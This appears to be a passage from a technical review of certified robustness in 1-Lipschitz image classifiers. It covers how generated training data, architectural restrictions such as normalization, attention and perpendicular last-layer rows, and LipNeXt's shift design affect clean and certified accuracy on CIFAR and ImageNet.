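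The next table shows the gains in percentage points for this network and for BRONet, whose figures come from Lai and colleagues. Each row compares networks of the same design and size:

| Dataset | Network | Clean | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256M | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68M | +5.6 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +12.0 |
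| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 256M | +4.7 | +7.1 | +6.6 | +5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, 68M | +7.3 | +8.9 | +8.6 | +6.9 |
| ImageNet | BRONet, 86M | +3.0 | +3.1 | +2.4 | +2.0 |

Generated data raises both clean accuracy and CRA in every row, whereas changing the loss usually raises one and lowers the other. On CIFAR-10, generated data also raises CRA much more than quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters does.

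Generated data reduces the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's total gap to the ordinary ResNet-18 from 19.8 points to 13.8, though the ResNet-18 trained without the extra images. The gains on ImageNet are modest, but ImageNet already has 1.3 million photographs, so adding two million generated images makes the training set only about 2.5 times as large.

Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) added generated images to the CIFAR-10 training data for four architectures, which raised certified accuracy by up to 5.28 points. Their best certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255 was 69.05%. The architectures with the widest gap between training and test accuracy gained the most, as expected if the extra images reduce overfitting. Training for more epochs also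 helped most when combined with generated data.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* reached 78.1% with a more accurate image generator and a filter. The generator had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 1.79 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.27 for the one in the group's previous work. A lower FID means that generated images resemble real ones more closely. The group then used an ordinary classifier to score how well each generated image matched its intended class, and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. Brau and colleagues credit generated data with up to 8 points of CRA in this paper.

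### The limits of generated data

A million generated images improve accuracy less than a million photographs would. If each doubling of the data adds 5 points, going from 50,000 images to about a million would raise Prach and Lampert's 62% by some 22 points, to 84%. The network that reached 78.1% had about a million generated images, by their count, and a more elaborate design, but it still scored 6 points lower than that.

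Part of the shortfall may come from networks that are too small for the larger dataset. Altstidl and colleagues found that adding one, five or ten million generated images removed most of the gap between training and test accuracy. A network that certifies 69% of test images with almost no gap also fails to certify about 30% of its training images. Since it no longer overfits, more images of the same kind can't help much unless the network can also fit them. This agrees with LipNeXt's results, where the 512-million-parameter version benefited more from generated data than the 256-million-parameter version.

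Prach and Lampert saw the same flattening when they trained 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size on up to a million generated images. The robust accuracy they estimated for randomized smoothing kept rising over the same range, so the generated images still contained useful information that the 1-Lipschitz networks did not use.

The generator also limits what generated images can add. It is trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so it can interpolate between them but can't reliably show what they omit. Even so, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used generators trained only on the original training set and closed much of the gap to adversarially trained networks that had extra real photographs. Even images drawn from a simple normal distribution, which don't look realistic, improved robustness. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training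 the network to behave smoothly on more inputs, not from new information about the classes.

The filter in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* uses a classifier that had learned from 940 million other images before it was adapted to CIFAR-10. The 78.1% result, and later results that reuse the filtered images, including LipNeXt's, therefore depend on more than the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

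For adversarial training, researchers have pushed generated data much further. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images from seven generator settings of different quality. They fitted the resulting loss with the formula

A/N^α + B·(1 + FID)^ζ/D^β + E·(1 + FID)^ε,

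where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The last term is the loss that remains with an unlimited network and unlimited data. It depends on FID, so a mediocre generator sets a limit that more of its images can't overcome.

Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record, using 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts a plateau near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance, which they also estimate at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. In their small study, people misread roughly a tenth of the attacked images because the attack had made the original label inappropriate.

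These forecasts don't carry over directly to 1-Lipschitz networks. They concern accuracy without certificates under an ℓ∞ attack that can change every colour value by up to 8/255. Such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than 12 times 36/255. Changes of length 36/255 are far too small to turn a horse into something else, so the larger attack making a tenth of the images invalid is no reason to expect a 90% ceiling at 36/255.

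## Do the architectural restrictions themselves cost accuracy?

A 1-Lipschitz network lacks several parts that ordinary image classifiers rely on, which could explain its lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, removing these parts lowers clean accuracy by only about one point if the network is allowed tiny margins, but the loss can be larger if it must have useful margins. On CIFAR-100, one avoidable restriction on the last layer lowered accuracy by almost five points.

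### Which parts have to go?

Batch normalization subtracts each channel's average over a batch of images and divides by the channel's standard deviation. The subtraction is harmless, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, magnifies differences in that channel tenfold. Most 1-Lipschitz networks therefore leave out batch normalization, and some keep only the subtraction.

Layer normalization, which transformers use, causes more trouble because it computes the standard deviation from each input separately. Brau and colleagues note that it can magnify differences between inputs without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. For example, it turns (0.01, −0.01) into (1, −1) and (−0.01, 0.01) into (−1, 1), which makes the distance between them a hundred times larger. The usual substitute again subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

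Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each window, for example a 2×2 block. It is still 1-Lipschitz if the windows don't overlap, because the largest of the four values can't change by more than the values themselves do. But it discards the other three, so two images that differ only in those values give the same output. 1-Lipschitz networks usually stack the pixels of each window into extra channels instead, which keeps every value.

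Many ordinary networks also average each channel over the whole image before the last layer. On an 8 × 8 grid, this average has a Lipschitz constant of 1/8, so it shrinks the difference between any two inputs at least eightfold. LipNeXt instead takes the square root of the sum of each channel's squared values. By the triangle inequality, this can't amplify a difference either, and it avoids the built-in factor of 1/8.

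An ordinary skip connection, x + g(x), can double distances even when g is 1-Lipschitz. LiResNet, CPL and SLL layers use forms of the skip connection with a tighter Lipschitz bound.

Attention is the hardest part to replace. An attention layer takes patches of the image, called tokens, and replaces each with a weighted average of values computed from all of them. The weights come from a softmax over the token's products with every token, so a small change in one token can shift weight between values that are far apart. Suppose the tokens are three numbers, u, t and −t, and all the trainable weights are 1. Near u = 0, the first token's output changes (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as u does. This factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs. Pixel values are limited, so a bound exists for images, but it may be far too large to be useful.

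One substitute computes the attention weights from squared distances between tokens instead of dot products. Luo and colleagues report that its Lipschitz bound no longer depends on the tokens' magnitude but still depends on their number. LipsFormer, a 2023 transformer, compares only the tokens' directions and also replaces layer normalization and the ordinary skip connections. Brau and colleagues consider such designs better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

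A tight Lipschitz bound can substantially lower a transformer's accuracy in language modeling. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports 21% accuracy on internet text for a 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz constant below 10, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. A version that matched the baseline's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴. Its true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller, but that bound is too large to certify robustness.

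However, ConvNeXt-Base doesn't use attention either, so the lack of attention can't explain why LipNeXt is so much less accurate than ConvNeXt-Base on ImageNet.

### One architecture with two losses

Prach and Lampert tested the restrictions together by building one architecture that they could train for either clean accuracy or certified robust accuracy (CRA). Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network uses ReLU, max pooling, batch normalization and random initial weights. Their usual 1-Lipschitz network replaces ReLU with MaxMin and max pooling with stacked patches, omits normalization, and initializes its layers as the identity.

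They found that the starting weights and batch normalization caused most of the trade-off between clean accuracy and CRA, especially in short training runs. Starting from the identity helps CRA, but high clean accuracy needs some randomness, so they started the shared architecture from random orthogonal weights. They also replaced batch normalization with a single normalization of the final scores s, which they moved into the loss:

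cross-entropy of softmax(s/(std(s) + t) − y).

Here std(s) is the standard deviation of the scores, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and t is a setting that controls how much margin the loss rewards.

Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a score of M and every other class a score of 0. The standard deviation of the scores is then about 0.3M, and the margin is divided by this plus t. At t = 0, the result is about 3.3 whatever M is, so a larger M does not help. At t = 1/10, it is about 0.1 for M = 0.01, 1.25 for M = 0.2 and 2.5 for M = 1, so it helps to raise M well above the 0.2 needed to certify an image at 36/255.

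With t = 0, the architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy, 0.8 points below the ordinary network's 94%. With t = 1/10, it reached 76.8% clean accuracy and a CRA of 61.7%, about the same as the usual 1-Lipschitz network's. No setting gave good results on both measures.

The accurate version is still 1-Lipschitz, because the division takes place only in the loss. But its CRA at 36/255 is 0.0%, which means that practically every correctly classified test image has a margin below 0.2, too small for the Lipschitz bound to certify the prediction at that radius.

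Prach and Lampert conclude that the architectural restrictions are not why 1-Lipschitz networks generalize poorly. The experiment supports this for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it is weaker evidence about CRA, because at t = 0 the loss cancels any overall shrinking of the scores. If the layers shrank every difference a thousandfold, the division in the loss would restore the scores to their usual size and the network could still be accurate, but its certified radii would be tiny.

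Their robust overfitting experiment partly answers this objection by showing that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the training images with large margins, but those networks did not generalize well. The networks in the other experiment generalized well without large margins, so neither experiment shows that the restrictions allow both at once.

### Near-orthogonal networks on ImageNet

The restrictions might cost more on a harder dataset. On ImageNet, even the AOC network tuned for accuracy alone was 7.9 points behind ResNet-50.

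Networks that are only approximately orthogonal come much closer to ordinary ones in accuracy. In *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition*, Qi, You and colleagues (2020) trained ImageNet classifiers called ISONets, which have neither normalization nor skip connections. The convolutions start as the identity, and a penalty in the loss keeps them close to orthogonal. The activation is a shifted ReLU, max(x, b), where b is trainable and starts at −1, so it leaves more values unchanged than an ordinary ReLU. A second version, R-ISONet, adds skip connections.

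The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet. "Plain" means a ResNet without normalization or skip connections. All the networks except the plain ones use dropout.

| Layers | ResNet | Plain | ISONet | R-ISONet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 69.2 |
| 34 | 73.4 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 73.4 |
| 50 | 76.4 | Failed | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| 101 | 78.0 | Failed | 71.0 | 77.1 |

R-ISONet, which has no batch normalization, stays within a point of ResNet's accuracy at every depth, so batch normalization isn't essential for good accuracy on ImageNet. The lack of skip connections matters more. ISONet, which has none, trails ResNet by 0.8 points with 18 layers and by 7.0 points with 101, because it stops improving at about 50 layers. 1-Lipschitz networks can avoid some of this loss by using residual layers with a tight Lipschitz bound.

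Near-orthogonal convolutions also need a suitable activation. When Qi and colleagues combined them with an ordinary ReLU in a 34-layer network, accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 63.1% for the plain network. With the shifted ReLU, it was 70.5% before they added dropout.

These networks provide no certificates, because the penalty only encourages orthogonality and nothing limits the skip connections or the last layer. The results therefore show that *approximate* orthogonality reduces accuracy little, but they don't show the effect of an exact constraint. Without the penalty, the 34-layer ISONet reached 68.6%. Accuracy rose to 70.5% with a coefficient of 0.0001 and fell to 69.3% when Qi and colleagues tripled the coefficient. This weakly suggests that some pressure towards orthogonality helps training, but too much interferes with learning the classes.

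A nonlinear 1-Lipschitz network with as many outputs as inputs must either bring some inputs closer together or leave some outputs unreachable. This follows from the Mazur–Ulam theorem, cited by Qi and colleagues, by which a map that preserves all distances and reaches every possible output must be linear apart from a fixed shift. MaxMin brings some inputs closer together by folding the space, even though it preserves the length of every gradient.

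### Perpendicular rows in the last layer

The last layer computes each class's score from its own row of weights. In many orthogonal networks, these rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) argue in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that this makes learning difficult when there are many classes. Since a row's length is fixed, training can raise its class's score only by turning the row. The other rows, of which there are 99 in a 100-class problem, must then turn too to stay perpendicular, which partly undoes what the network has learned about their classes.

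The certificate doesn't need this restriction. It only needs the length of the difference between two classes' rows, as in Tobler and colleagues' certifier. If the layers before the last one are together 1-Lipschitz, an image that the network assigns to class l has a certified radius of

the smallest value of (f_l − f_i)/‖w_l − w_i‖ over all other classes i,

where f_l and f_i are the scores and w_l and w_i are the rows. This holds for any rows. When Singla and colleagues removed all limits on the rows, many of them grew long and the certified radii shrank. They therefore kept each row's length at 1 but let its direction change freely, which they call last layer normalization.

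The next table shows results on CIFAR-100 for LipConvnets, the plain networks with SOC layers. CRA is at 36/255:

| Network | Clean, perpendicular rows | Clean, free directions | CRA, perpendicular rows | CRA, free directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipConvnet-5 | 42.7 | 45.9 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| LipConvnet-15 | 42.9 | 47.7 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| LipConvnet-25 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| LipConvnet-40 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |

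LipConvnet-15 improves the most, by 4.8 points in clean accuracy and 4.7 points in CRA. Both measures rise at every depth, so the change doesn't trade one for the other. The gain is smallest in the deepest network, where other training problems may matter more.

On CIFAR-10, where each row must be perpendicular to only nine others, Singla and colleagues found no significant gain, which fits their explanation. Lack of room for the classes is a less likely cause, because even the most spread-out arrangement of 100 rows of length 1 places them only 0.5% farther apart than perpendicular rows. The perpendicular layer could therefore separate the classes almost as widely, but training seems to have trouble finding good weights for it.

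ImageNet has a thousand classes, so perpendicular rows could reduce accuracy even more there. The experiments in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* didn't use last layer normalization, which may account for part of the AOC network's 7.9-point deficit.

### Why single-channel convolutions become shifts

Modern convolutional networks save computation with depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. An ordinary network can learn any filter for each channel, such as a blur or an edge detector. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that rules out nearly all of these filters in a network that preserves lengths. With circular padding and a stride of 1, a single-channel convolution preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution can then only shift the image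 and possibly reverse its sign.

Qi and colleagues showed that a convolution preserves all lengths if and only if its kernel has length 1 and is perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. It follows that the kernel can have only one nonzero weight, which must be 1 or −1 for the kernel to have length 1. To see why, suppose a one-dimensional kernel has two or more nonzero weights, with a the first and b the last. When a copy is shifted so that its a lines up with the original's b, no other nonzero weights overlap. The dot product of the kernel and its copy is therefore ab, which isn't zero, so the two aren't perpendicular. The same argument works in two dimensions if a and b are the first and last nonzero weights in reading order.

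This proof needs an image that is large compared with the kernel, because circular padding can otherwise create extra overlaps. On a circular row of just three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all lengths, so the theorem fails there. Hu and colleagues' own proof misses this case because it relies on the squared weights adding up to 1 and the weights adding up to 1 or −1, and this kernel meets both conditions. An image at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high is large enough for a k × k kernel, so the theorem holds for the small kernels that networks normally use.

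The theorem doesn't apply to convolutions that mix channels. For example, a layer can turn one channel into two, with half the sum of neighbouring pixels in the first and half their difference in the second. The first channel is a blurred copy of the image, the second shows its edges, and together they have the same L2 norm as the original. An orthogonal network can therefore blur an image as long as another channel keeps the detail that blurring removes.

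### Shifts, padding and position in LipNeXt

LipNeXt uses shifts as its only way to move information between pixels before the final pooling. Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves some of them by one pixel up, down, left or right, and rotates them back. Hu and colleagues varied the share of channels that move in the 256-million-parameter network, without generated data. CRA is at 36/255:

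| Channels that move | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 CRA | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 53.6 | 40.8 | 32.0 |
| A quarter | 85.0 | 73.2 | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| All | 79.0 | 67.4 | 52.5 | 39.1 |

Without shifts, the network processes every pixel separately until the final pooling, so a large drop is expected. Shifting every channel also lowers CRA, by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues suspect that the network then loses information about the features' original positions.

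Circular padding also treats all positions alike, so the network can't distinguish the centre of an image from its edge. Padding with zeros marks the edges, but it discards the values that a shift pushes out of the image, so the shift no longer preserves lengths. LipNeXt keeps circular padding and adds a trainable number to each pixel position. This doesn't affect the Lipschitz bound, because the same number cancels when one image's values are subtracted from another's.

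With these position numbers, circular padding gave a CRA of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 and zero padding gave 72.6%. Without them, zero padding was slightly better, at 72.4% compared with 72.1% for circular padding. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where all four results were between 43.2% and 44.1%. The choice of padding therefore makes little difference once the network has some information about position.

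Hu and colleagues didn't test LipNeXt with orthogonal convolutions added, so these ablations don't show what it loses by having no convolutions. Indirect evidence suggests the loss is small. Hu and colleagues cite MetaFormer, an earlier study in which unconstrained networks still performed well when operations without trainable weights replaced their depthwise convolutions. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt also has a slightly higher CRA on CIFAR-10 than BRONet, which has convolutions and about the same number of parameters.

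### Costs that depend on the margin

On CIFAR-10, when training required little or no margin, a 1-Lipschitz network came within 0.8 points of an ordinary network's accuracy in Prach and Lampert's experiment, and the small AOC network came within 1.5. The loosest network in the sweep over Lipschitz constants was 4.4 points behind. All of these networks are subject to many restrictions at once, so the smallest gap suggests that the restrictions reduce clean accuracy only slightly on this dataset when margins don't matter.

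The larger accuracy loss from perpendicular rows is consistent with this, because CIFAR-100 has more classes and the LipConvnets had to produce useful margins as well as correct predictions. A network can make up for shrunken differences by relying on tiny differences in its scores, but not if it needs a margin of 0.2.

It's hard to measure how much each restriction lowers accuracy at a fixed margin, because removing one often makes the certificate useless. Accuracy under attack can be compared without certificates, and by that measure the adversarially trained ResNet-18 beat the most robust constrained network. But the two networks were also trained with different losses, so the restrictions may explain only part of the difference.
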